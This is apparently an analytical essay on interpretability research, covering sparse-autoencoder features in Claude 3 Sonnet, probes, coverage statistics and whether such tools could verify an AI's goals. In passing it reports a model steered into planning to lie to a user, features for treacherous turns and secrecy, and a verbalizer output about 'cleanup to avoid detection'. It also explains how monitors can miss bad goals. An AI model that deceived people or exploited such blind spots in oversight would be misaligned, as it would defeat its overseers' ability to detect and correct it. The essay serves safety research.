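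In the 2023 paper, Bricken and colleagues studied a language model with one round of attention and one layer of neurons, which they called in some sense the simplest language model that "we profoundly don't understand". The features they could check most rigorously were also simple, such as those for Arabic script and DNA sequences. The excitement went well beyond these results. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* introduced the paper to general readers by explaining why anyone would want to look inside an AI, which was to see whether it was running something like "do the thing" or something more like "trick the humans into thinking I'm doing the thing". The post said nobody had been able to look until then. But a one-layer model is too simple to trick anybody, and nobody yet knew whether the method would work on a large one.

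### Thirty-four million features

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, the medium-sized model that Anthropic was selling at the time. Anthropic did not disclose the model's size. (Ryzhenkov and Volkov of Palisade Research referred to "7B" models, meaning seven billion weights, in their summary of the paper for policymakers, but that figure is their own.) The team trained three sparse autoencoders, also called dictionaries, on activations recorded halfway through the model. Many features in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

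| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Features left (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the dictionaries captured at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

The most famous feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was the most active feature on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages, and it responded to pictures of the bridge although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the team fixed it at ten times its highest natural value, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Anthropic later let the public talk to a version with the feature turned up, which was available for about a day. Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, reports that when he asked it for names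 for a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

A less famous but more impressive feature responds to bugs in Python, C and Scheme but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. When the team raised its activation on correct code, the model produced a false error message. When they lowered it on faulty code, the model predicted what the code would have printed without the bug. With a slightly different prompt, the model rewrote the code correctly, although this effect depended on the details of the prompt.

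Templeton and colleagues also searched for features that might matter for safety, and found some for backdoors in code, flattery, scam emails, biological weapons, secrecy, biding one's time and treacherous turns. When they raised the secrecy feature to five times its maximum, the model used its scratchpad to plan to lie to the user. They also asked the model to forget a word, which a language model can't do but normally claims to have done. When they raised a feature for internal conflict, the model repeated the word and explained that it couldn't forget it.

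Transluce studied a smaller model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, and a mistake that people were sharing online. When asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, the model chose 9.11. Transluce's researchers had gathered statistics on which texts most strongly activated each position in the network, and had trained another AI to summarise those texts in English. They looked at the positions that were most active during the mistake, especially on the word "bigger". According to the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, some of the most active positions had summaries about the 9/11 attacks, dates in general, or Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model answered correctly.

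### How far a result should move a forecast

A result is strong evidence for a hypothesis if it is much more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. If it is about equally likely either way, it is weak evidence, however remarkable it may be. Let *S* be the hypothesis that researchers will one day read goals well enough to verify alignment, and let *E* be the results of 2023 and 2024. Bayes' rule gives the probability of *S* after seeing *E*:

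$$P(S\mid E)=\frac{P(S)\,P(E\mid S)}{P(S)\,P(E\mid S)+P(\text{not }S)\,P(E\mid \text{not }S)}$$

Suppose two people both give goal-reading a 20% chance of eventually succeeding, and both think the results had a 0.9 chance of appearing if it will succeed. The first thinks they had a 0.75 chance of appearing even if it will fail. She computes 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60, and 0.18 out of a total of 0.78 is 23%, so her estimate barely changes. The second thinks the results had only a 0.3 chance of appearing if it will fail. He computes 0.18 and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and 0.18 out of a total of 0.42 is 43%, more than double his starting estimate. The two can agree about every experiment and still reach these different estimates, because they disagree about how likely such results were if goal-reading never works.

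For the safety features, the second number should be high. Within days of the paper, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *I Am the Golden Gate Bridge* (2024) that such features "have to exist", because people constantly deceive one another and a model without a concept of deception would predict their writing badly. Templeton and colleagues also wrote that training on varied text should produce such features, since the text surely included countless stories of betrayal, yes-men and killer robots.

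The texts that most strongly activated the "treacherous turns" feature include a complaint about platforms that bring in advertising once they dominate a market, and a warning that a prosecutor can go back on a promise after the defendant confesses. The texts for "biding time" include scenes of people waiting for revenge. The model needed these human concepts to predict human text. It would need them whether or not anyone could ever read its goals, so finding them is only weak evidence that anyone could.

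*Anthropic announces interpretability advances*, another post from May 2024, made this complaint more sharply. Its example is an AI told to look for cancer treatments, which will think a great deal about viruses and human death whether it plans to prevent deaths or cause them. A commenter replied that most interpretability researchers would accept this. He thought finding single features was a necessary first step towards tracing how features cause one another, and that few people mistook it for a solution. He was probably right about the researchers. But one would expect to see that first step completed even if the work failed later, so it is weak evidence of eventual success.

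Selection also raises the second number, because a team that searches millions of features and publishes the best ones can fill a paper in either world. Mowshowitz asked how much of the work was a demo and how much was typical. Templeton and colleagues said they picked their first examples for having straightforward interpretations, and they called their showpiece of multi-step reasoning "somewhat cherry-picked". In it, the model had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Features for Bryant, the Lakers, Los Angeles, California and capital cities all contributed to the answer, Sacramento. But the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and the team found it by measuring which features changed the answer.

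*Scaling Monosemanticity* also reported a fairer test. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation of each of 100 features and 100 neurons chosen at random, and the explanations were scored on how well they predicted new activations. The features did significantly better. This is good evidence that features are easier to interpret than neurons, although it doesn't establish that the typical feature is easy to interpret.

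The scaling result is stronger evidence, because it could have gone the other way. Templeton and colleagues recall that, after the 2023 paper, a major concern was that the method might not work on large models, either for engineering reasons or because large models operate differently. Olah told the New York Times in May 2024 that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". A few weeks later, as Willison noted, OpenAI announced a similar result for GPT-4, with 16 million patterns. These results made it less likely that superposition could not be untangled, which would have made reading an AI's goals much harder.

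How much evidence that the method scales should raise someone's confidence in goal-reading depends on what other obstacles remain. Suppose someone gives the method a 60% chance of scaling and, if it does, a one in three chance that everything else works out. Their forecast for goal-reading starts at 0.6 × ⅓ = 20% and rises to 33% once the method has scaled. A pessimist who gives scaling the same 60% chance, but everything after it only one in sixty, starts at 1% and ends at 1.7%. Both have reasoned correctly and multiplied their forecast by the same factor, but the pessimist remains almost certain of failure because he always thought the hard part came after scaling. Even at the start, he thought that if goal-reading failed, the method would probably have scaled first.

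In 2021, before any of these results appeared, Yudkowsky predicted that researchers would have an interesting pattern to point at and no answer to the question that mattered. Because he already expected interesting patterns, finding them gave him little new evidence. Olah, who is much more hopeful, also thought a lot of work remained. Two months after the Sonnet paper, he contributed a piece titled "The Next Five Hurdles" to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024).

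Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more hopeful. He wrote in a 2025 essay that recent advances had opened up the "tantalizing possibility" that people could succeed at understanding AI systems before the systems become overwhelmingly powerful. Like the pessimists, he was frank about the present lack of understanding, which he called essentially unprecedented in the history of technology.

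### How much of the model the features covered

One reason to think that the hard part came later is that the dictionaries missed so much. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues could find features for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest dictionary. They also looked at chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that whether a dictionary included a concept depended mostly on how often the concept came up in text. A dictionary had an even chance of including a concept when the concept's frequency was roughly one divided by the number of live features, which for the largest dictionary is about once in 12 million tokens.

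By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary of about a billion live features, roughly 80 times as many. Templeton and colleagues thought they had quite likely found orders of magnitude fewer features than Sonnet contains, and expected that finding them all, in every layer, would take much more computing power than training the model had. They concluded that the field would need far more efficient methods.

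Sonnet's activations can represent a concept that has no dedicated feature. For example, they can refer to New York City if one feature stands for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state. Coverage is therefore better than a simple count suggests. But this doesn't help an auditor much, because she would have to know which combination to look for, and the combinations that matter most for safety may be ones that nobody has written about.

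Even the features that Templeton and colleagues found are less specific than their names suggest. Aizi (2024), in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, praised the paper, especially the code-error feature, but worried that naming features after the texts that activate them most gives a false sense of security. He wrote that most of the time the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had reported something similar in gentler terms. Strong activations almost always occurred on text about the bridge, while weaker ones also occurred on text about other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. They had also argued that the strongest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour. That is a reasonable defence if the aim is to understand typical behaviour, but an overseer watching for a rare event has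 more reason to care about weak activations.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" also acknowledged a gap that matters more for verification. It showed that when a feature is strongly active, its concept is present. It was harder to show that the feature becomes active whenever the concept is present, and beyond a basic check with the Golden Gate Bridge, the paper left this to future work. Without that evidence, an inactive feature gives little assurance that its concept is absent.

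None of this contradicts the paper, which is more cautious than much of the criticism. Templeton and colleagues distinguish knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying. They write that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety", only that many seem plausibly useful. They think the more interesting question is when the features become active.

### Ten predictions and a score

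Stephen Casper, who had long argued that interpretability researchers should show their methods are useful on practical tasks, tried to measure how surprising the May 2024 paper was. On 5 May he published a list of ten things that Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders might accomplish, with a probability for each. He scored the paper in *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024) on the day it came out. It had accomplished three of the ten, the same three he had given more than a 50% chance.

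Casper's scoring rule gave the paper 1 − *p* points for each thing it did, where *p* is the probability he had given it, and took away *p* points for each thing it did not do. The total is therefore the number of accomplishments minus the number he expected. The paper scored −0.74, because he had expected 3.74 accomplishments and it achieved 3. Casper described this as underperforming. Since the shortfall was small, the result should have made him only slightly more pessimistic.

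Casper was waiting for, among other things, a demonstration that features could be used to find and remove a harmful behaviour at least as well as existing methods. He argued that steering the model into calling itself a bridge shows that an effect is possible in a case where the researchers already knew where to look. In the comments he described a better experiment, in which researchers would first commit to a list of changes they wanted to make to a model, then try to make them with features, and compare the results with those of fine-tuning and other familiar techniques.

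Casper's claim that the paper had no baseline is a little too strong. In a few cases, Templeton and colleagues built a simple direction from the same examples they had used to find a feature, by subtracting the activations on the negative examples from those on the positive ones. They couldn't make sense of any of these directions from the texts that activated them, and in most cases steering with them failed where steering with the feature worked. But they tested only directions built from very few examples, and said it remained to be seen whether the features' advantage would be compelling in practice. Researchers have since documented shortcomings in sparse autoencoders that make Casper's demand for a baseline look well judged.

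Casper's case doesn't depend on a view about superhuman AI. He thought sparse autoencoders could be useful, and pointed to other work that had applied them to tasks the researchers hadn't handpicked. It bothered him that Anthropic justified its research by its value for safety but kept publishing illustrations. He had begun to wonder whether "safety washing" explained the agenda better than practical safety work did. Several commenters found this harsh, because it is important to know whether a method works on large models and independent researchers couldn't have run that experiment. They have a point about the value of the work, but Casper's score concerns only how much more hopeful the work should make anyone.

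### A problem that somebody declared solved

Casper also worried about weak evidence reaching people who can't judge it, which had already happened. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed in a 2023 briefing to the US president, and later in a statement to the UK Parliament, that unspecified "recent advancements" had "resolved" the issue of AI models being black boxes. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, made the same claim to the US Senate. The statement's signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen.

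The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* records what followed. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false, and that no reasonable misreading could explain it. Carmack said that he hadn't proofread what he signed, and that it was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Casado admitted when pressed that it wasn't true. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, nobody involved has corrected it with either government. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had researched how to scale up sparse autoencoders, said in 2024 that it was quite accurate to say that people don't understand how neural networks work.

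Casper thought Anthropic bore some of the blame, because headlines such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" encourage the misconception. Commenters answered that Olah's team had always been clear about how much was left to do, and that Andreessen Horowitz was at fault. Casper called this basically fair, though he still asked where the misconception had come from. The 2023 briefing can't have relied on the May 2024 paper, but it shows how differently people read the same research. Some influential people had concluded that the problem was solved, while the researchers were still asking whether their method would work on a commercial model.

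### The applause and the five-line program

Yudkowsky writes in the supplement that he applauded hard as soon as the Transluce demonstration ended. It was the first time he had seen anyone directly debug a language model's thought by finding an influence inside the numbers and removing it to fix a problem, though he acknowledged that somebody might have done something like it before. He also noted that the debugging would have been trivial if the fault had been in a five-line Python program.

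To see what he means by writing the program, suppose a program compares 9.11 with 9.9 by splitting each number at the point and comparing the pieces as whole numbers. The 9s are equal and 11 is more than 9, so the program declares 9.11 bigger. A programmer could find the faulty line by reading the code, replace it with an ordinary comparison of decimals, and know that the program was now right for every pair of numbers. Transluce's researchers needed statistics on every position in the network, a second AI to summarise them, and a lot of ingenuity. Their fix can't simply stay in place, because the model needs its knowledge of dates for other questions. Knowing why the model got this comparison wrong also doesn't explain how it compares decimals correctly in other cases.

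Yudkowsky and Soares compare the achievement to climbing one foot up a thousand-foot mountain. Elsewhere in the supplement, they guess that interpretability would have to advance by a factor of 50 to 5,000 before it could deal with the big problems. They also guess that in early 2025 interpretability had about 0.1% as many people and 0.01% as much funding as the work on making AI more capable.

These are guesses, and the range is very wide. If the field's progress doubled every year, it would need a little under six years to grow fiftyfold and a little over twelve to grow five-thousandfold. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the field will catch up at its current pace, because each new generation of models is also much more complex than the last. But the field got from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet in eight months with little funding, so more money might buy a lot of progress. That is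 presumably why they still want somebody to spend a billion dollars on it.

### Yudkowsky's 2006 test

Yudkowsky described on Manifold what would count for more than finding a bridge, a bug or a date. Manifold is a website where people bet play money on questions, and the price of a bet serves as a probability. His question, *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern...*, is about whether anyone will find something inside a large language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI researchers and cognitive scientists in 2006. He chose 2006 as an arbitrary date before the rise of deep learning.

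He starts from an experiment on GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights. Researchers found where the model stored the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France, and changed the model so that it placed the tower in Rome. The altered model could then give directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower from Berlin. But the researchers hadn't shown how the model worked out directions. They had found a simple fact, which a programmer in the early days of AI could have typed in by hand as in(Eiffel-Tower, Rome).

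The exclusions are strict. If researchers discovered that a language model represents places by spatial coordinates, Yudkowsky would call it a mighty triumph but wouldn't count it, because video games did the same long before 2006. Linear regression, nearest-neighbour matching and principal components analysis (standard statistical methods) don't count, nor do learning algorithms that neuroscientists already knew. A discovery would count if it revealed a representation behind some ability that older AI lacked, such as inventing a funny new joke or carrying on a realistic conversation. A January 2025 note, which Manifold generated automatically from one of his comments, gives "Being able to talk like a person" as an example.

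The results of 2023 and 2024 almost certainly fail to meet this standard. They included features for DNA, bridges, buggy code and Bible verses, but people already knew about all of these in 2006, so finding them inside a model did not reveal a new concept. Traders were not confident that better results would appear, and in May 2026, less than eight months before the deadline, the price stood at 26%.

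Anthropic's workspace paper probably doesn't qualify, although it is one of the more plausible candidates since then because it is about how a language model organises its thinking and not only about which concepts it has. Yudkowsky's exclusions cover ideas from neuroscience up to 2006, and global workspace theory, which describes a small store of information that many processes can use, dates from the 1980s. The lens is also unlikely to reveal anything surprising, since it outputs words from the model's vocabulary, and nearly all of those had meanings in 2006. Hand-written programs could reason from webs to spiders to eight legs decades ago. An argument for counting the paper would have to rest on how the model uses the workspace to do something that older systems couldn't, such as choosing a rhyme and then rewriting the line to reach it. The researchers showed that this happens but didn't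 decode how.

The most obvious objection to the test is that it explicitly depends on Yudkowsky's personal judgment, and he has argued for years that interpretability isn't close to success. A price of 26% therefore combines the chance that a serious candidate appears with the chance that he would accept it. Traders could reach 26% from a 40% chance of the first and a 65% chance of the second, or from an 80% chance of the first and only about a one in three chance of the second. The two cases imply very different things about the state of the research. In his favour, he published his exclusions, with examples, so anyone can see if he later tightens them. It is also hard to think of a neutral judge of whether a concept is new.

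A more serious objection is that safety may not need unfamiliar concepts. Deception, theft and revenge are very old ideas, and an overseer checking whether an AI intends any of them needs a tool that reliably recognises familiar concepts. The most useful verbalizer output about Claude Mythos Preview was "cleanup to avoid detection", which anyone in 2006 would have understood. Yudkowsky's side can answer with Soares's story of the laboratory AI, where deception arises from general problem-solving steps that nobody would label as deceptive. If so, researchers would have to understand the problem-solving itself, which is close to what the 2006 test asks for. The test therefore suits Yudkowsky's claim that nobody knows how language models do what is new about them, but it is a poor measure of whether anyone could catch one plotting in familiar terms.

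The test is therefore limited evidence in the same way as the papers. Suppose again that goal-reading has a 20% chance of succeeding. Suppose also that the 2006 test has a 50% chance of being met if goal-reading will succeed, since familiar concepts may be enough, and a 20% chance if it won't. The overall chance of a "yes" is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 26%, the same as the market price in May 2026. A "yes" would raise the forecast for goal-reading from 20% to 38%, and a "no" would lower it to about 14%. Pessimists who discount a feature for treacherous turns because it was likely to appear anyway would also have to discount an unmet deadline in December 2026.

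## Finding one bad goal and ruling out all of them

Researchers can detect a bad goal with one good piece of evidence that a model has it, but to verify alignment they have to rule out every bad goal. No single observation can do that, so they have to search, and they need grounds for thinking the search would have found a bad goal if the model had one. Finding nothing can be weak evidence. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a strongly active feature was good evidence that its concept was present, but an inactive feature was poor evidence that the concept was absent.

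Even a poor mine detector is useful when it finds a mine. But to declare a field safe, the people clearing it have to know how deep the detector reaches and whether it responds to mines with plastic casings. Similarly, ruling out bad goals in an AI requires knowing an interpretability tool's coverage, meaning the share of possible bad goals that the tool would reveal.

### What a clean result is worth

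Suppose that 10% of models like the one under test have a bad goal. A tool catches 90% of bad goals and wrongly flags 1% of good models. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have a bad goal, and the tool flags 90 of them and passes 10. Of the 900 good models, it flags 9 and passes 891. A model with a clean result is therefore one of 901, of which 10 are bad, so its chance of having a bad goal has fallen from 10% to about 1.1%. In general, if *p* is the chance of a bad goal before the test, *c* is the share of bad goals the tool catches and *f* is the share of good models it wrongly flags, then

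$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{clean})=\frac{p\,(1-c)}{p\,(1-c)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

Yudkowsky, who would settle for far less than certainty, could hardly object to 1.1%. What a pessimist disputes is the 90%. Here is what happens to the example if the tool catches fewer bad goals and nothing else changes:

| Share of bad goals caught | Chance of a bad goal after an alarm | Chance of a bad goal after a clean result |
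|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 85% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 53% | 9.2% |

An alarm is worth investigating even if the tool misses nine bad goals in ten. A clean result from that tool provides little reassurance, since it lowers the chance of a bad goal only from 10% to 9.2%. Researchers can therefore use a detector to find bad goals without knowing what share of them it catches, but they need to know that share to judge how much a clean result lowers the chance that one is present.

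Adding a second tool may help a lot or not at all. If it also catches 90% of bad goals, and its misses are independent of the first tool's, it catches 9 of the 10 bad models that slipped through. The chance that a model with two clean results has a bad goal is then about 0.11%. But if both tools miss the same kind of goal, all 10 bad models pass again and the chance stays near 1.1%. Neel Nanda's argument for layering several imperfect defences depends on how often the defences miss the same goals. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations are likely to miss the same rare concepts, and every tool that reads activations will miss a goal that doesn't affect them on the inputs the researchers tried.

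### Why nobody can state the coverage

The direct way to measure coverage is to build models with known bad goals and count how many the tool catches. If it caught ten out of ten, its true rate could still be as low as 74%, because a tool with that rate would catch all ten about one time in twenty. By the same standard, showing that it catches at least 99% would take about 300 successes in a row. The test models would also have to resemble the ones that training might produce by accident, and nobody has a catalogue of those to sample from.

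Some researchers hoped to avoid sampling by listing everything inside the model, a plan called enumerative safety. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trace it to Elhage and colleagues, who wanted to identify and enumerate all of a model's features, and to Olah, who in 2023 gave "a model will never lie" as an example of what one might then check. A complete list would still not expose the laboratory AI in Soares's story, because its deception lay in how ordinary steps fitted together. But it would let researchers know how many of the model's concepts they had covered, which they don't know now.

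In a July 2024 update, Anthropic researchers tried to measure this for single features. They distinguished a feature's specificity, the chance that the concept is present when the feature is active, from its sensitivity, the chance that the feature is active when the concept is present. For each of the four concepts they had highlighted in Claude 3 Sonnet, they had a newer model rate how relevant the concept was to each of 160,000 snippets of text, to see how often the matching feature was active on the relevant ones. The snippets contained too few examples of the Golden Gate Bridge to draw any conclusion about its feature. The other three features did not match the loose concepts that the team had associated with them. The researchers found some evidence that several features together represent a broad topic, but they did not know whether this explained all the gaps. The bridge result is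 more worrying for an auditor, because a plan that a model would carry out only in exceptional circumstances is likely to be rarer in any sample of text than a famous bridge.

### What the autoencoder leaves out

An autoencoder rebuilds a model's activations imperfectly, and no feature represents the part it fails to rebuild. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of short forum posts, estimates that when researchers replace one layer's activations with the autoencoder's version, the model usually predicts text only about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq extrapolated this estimate from published curves that relate computing power to performance. Studying circuits would require inserting autoencoders at several layers at once, which could reduce performance further.

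The score that papers usually report makes the damage from using an autoencoder's version of a layer's activations look small, because it compares that damage with the effect of replacing the activations with zeros. Suppose a model's average prediction error is 2.0 normally, 12.0 with zeros in that layer and 2.2 with the autoencoder's version. By this measure, the autoencoder recovers 98% of the model's performance. But if the developers needed ten times as much computing power to reduce the error from 2.2 to 2.0, the missing 2% equals the entire improvement they got from that increase.

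Olah thinks that much of what is missing consists of rare features. In a note in the same July 2024 update, he wrote that the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, whereas Claude knew about small coffee shops and could answer questions about street intersections. He reckoned that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places, and so that Claude had at least a hundred times as many features as the team had found. He called the missing features a kind of dark matter and wrote that, barring a breakthrough, it may be "effectively impossible" to resolve features rarer than some level. He added that these features matter less because they are uncommon. That is true of coffee shops, but a goal that a model acts on only once could be extremely important.

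Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so we can't count the ones a dictionary has missed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by making artificial activations from features they chose themselves. They picked 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation vector by adding about 20 of them. Then they trained four popular types of autoencoder on these vectors, setting each one to the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time.

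When every feature was equally common, one type, called TopK, found 99.9% of them. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each snapshot and sets the rest to zero. The other three types found almost none, and one found 3 out of 3,200. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common ones.

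In this second test, all four types accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, so the usual measure of quality could not distinguish the dictionary that had found 43% of the features from the ones that had found under a tenth. Real features may be easier to find than random directions, and TopK's success in the easy case shows that the method can work. But a researcher cannot tell from the 71% alone what share of the features a dictionary has found.

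### Different runs, different dictionaries

If an autoencoder found the features a model really uses, training it twice should give the same features. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training pairs of autoencoders on the same model, with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. An algorithm paired each feature in one autoencoder with its best counterpart in the other. The researchers counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same counterpart, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 would be an identical direction).

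Two autoencoder training runs on a small model, Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their roughly 32,000 features. On Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, 30% were shared. When nine autoencoders were trained on the small model, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had a clear meaning. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it was active. The closest feature in the run it was compared with was a vague one for characters inside longer words.

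The older kind of autoencoder, which uses the density penalty, was more stable, and earlier work on it had found that over 90% of features were shared in a small model. Longer training also improved stability. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, which is a problem for enumeration because researchers need them to find rare concepts.

Later work suggests that the orphans, the features specific to one run, may not matter much. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study which found that these features contribute little to rebuilding the activations or predicting text, and that they lie in small regions of the activation space that are much the same from run to run. On this account, two runs divide up much the same space differently, like two maps of one country with different county boundaries. This is a good answer for anyone who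 wants to know roughly what a model is processing, but it helps less with an audit that has to check every feature, because there is no single list of features and their number depends on how the autoencoder divided the space.

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether more data would make autoencoders learn the same features. They compared autoencoders trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For one type of autoencoder on the model Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. The autoencoders rebuilt activations about as well as the reference long before their features agreed with it. The team also proved that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge as the data grows, but the proof assumes that there is only one best dictionary, apart from the order of the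 features. Enumerative safety depends on something close to that assumption holding in real models.

Evidence from sparse autoencoder dictionaries of different sizes suggests that their features may not be basic units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask et al. (2025) moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some improved the smaller dictionary, which showed that it had been incomplete, while others could replace features it already had. They then trained another autoencoder on the feature directions themselves and found that many features from the larger dictionary broke down into combinations of features from a smaller one. The larger dictionary was therefore more complete, but its features were no closer to basic units. They recommend looking for such units with other methods or choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

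### Features from networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has learned no concepts and can't have a goal. If an autoencoder trained on such a network produced features that looked as meaningful as those from a trained model, then looking meaningful would be poor evidence that a feature reflects anything the model has learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found roughly this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and trained autoencoders on each normal model and on several randomised versions, including the model before training. As a control, they fed the normal model random noise in place of each word. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, and they scored each description by whether it let a language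 model tell where in a text the feature was active. The control scored close to chance, while the trained and randomised networks had similar scores, especially among the larger models. Heap and colleagues suggest that the sparse structure may already be in the text, and that a random network preserves it.

Features from the randomised networks tended to respond to a single word or a few words in every layer, while features from the trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers. The autoencoders had therefore picked up something that the trained models had learned. The standard scores did not reflect this, so a high score does not show that an autoencoder has captured what a model learned in training.

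Korznikov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on trained models by restricting the autoencoder instead of the network. In the loosest version, each feature's direction started at random and could turn by at most 37 degrees (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction), so "random" somewhat overstates the restriction. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. They scored 0.69 on finding known concepts, compared with 0.72, and 0.73 on editing specific facts, compared with 0.72. These scores are still much closer than one would expect if they measured whether an autoencoder had found the right directions.

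### Harmful intent and the simple probe

This might matter less if autoencoders were still good at the jobs people wanted them for. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had invested heavily in autoencoders, published a test of one such job. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect whether a user's request to the model Gemma 2 9B was harmful. They deliberately made the task difficult by including harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are pieces of text designed to trick a model into complying, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one to count the words in a dangerous question. They trained their detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that the detectors had not seen.

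The team compared an ordinary linear probe, which can use all of a layer's activations, with probes that could use only one or a few autoencoder features. They expected the ordinary probe to do better on familiar examples and the feature probes to do better on unfamiliar ones, because a probe built from a few meaningful concepts should be harder to fool. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on familiar examples and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single feature could not fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 features could, and it also handled new examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

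The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. On unfamiliar examples it scored up to 0.048 lower than the probe on the original activations, so the autoencoder threw away some information about harmful intent. Smith and colleagues could not determine why the features did badly. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, or it may have one that the autoencoder missed. An auditor who finds no feature for a bad goal faces the same two possibilities.

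The autoencoder did help the team find a flaw in their data. Its feature for question marks separated the two groups suspiciously well, revealing that only their harmless examples contained questions. Fixing this made the ordinary probe better too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could also spot such flaws. DeepMind's team decided to set aside fundamental research on sparse autoencoders for the time being. They no longer expected the tool to transform the field and suspected that the field had over-invested in it, though they did not call it useless.

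The simple probe's strong performance is useful for detection, because probes need little enough compute to run on every conversation. It helps much less with verification, because this probe detects only a user's intent. To build a probe for a model's own bad goal, researchers would need examples of the model with and without that goal. If they could sort those examples reliably, they could already do most of what they want the probe for.

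### Olah's hurdles and Segerie's objection

The researchers who developed these methods did not think they were nearly finished. In July 2024, Olah listed five hurdles that he expected the field to meet after its progress on superposition. One was missing features, the dark matter. Two more were superposition across several layers and superposition in the attention mechanism, which an autoencoder trained on a single layer can't untangle. Another was interference weights, which are connections between features that exist only because the features share space, like the false readings for bread and chair in the triangle example. The last was zooming out, or getting from millions of small parts to an understanding of the whole. He wrote that the task of understanding the network would come after these hurdles.

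Olah was optimistic because he thought that people could work on the hurdles in parallel and that few had tried. A year later, interference weights were still an obstacle. Olah and colleagues called them a central issue for anyone who wants to reason about a model as a whole, and said that graphs explaining one example at a time had been studied mainly to avoid them. Studying one example at a time can be enough for detection but not for verification, which concerns what the model would do on every input.

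A year before Olah's list, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) that whatever task someone has in mind for interpretability, it is "probably better to do it without it". If DeepMind announced that it had caught a model deceiving people, he wrote, its researchers would far more likely have used ordinary prompting than interpretability alone. He recommended checking a model's answers for consistency, attacking it with adversarial inputs and monitoring its written reasoning. He thought enumerative safety was doomed because individual features are not dangerous in themselves. A feature for guns might belong to a system that detects guns. A model's awareness of its own situation probably draws on features for the date, its location and what its users want, and removing those would make the model less competitive.

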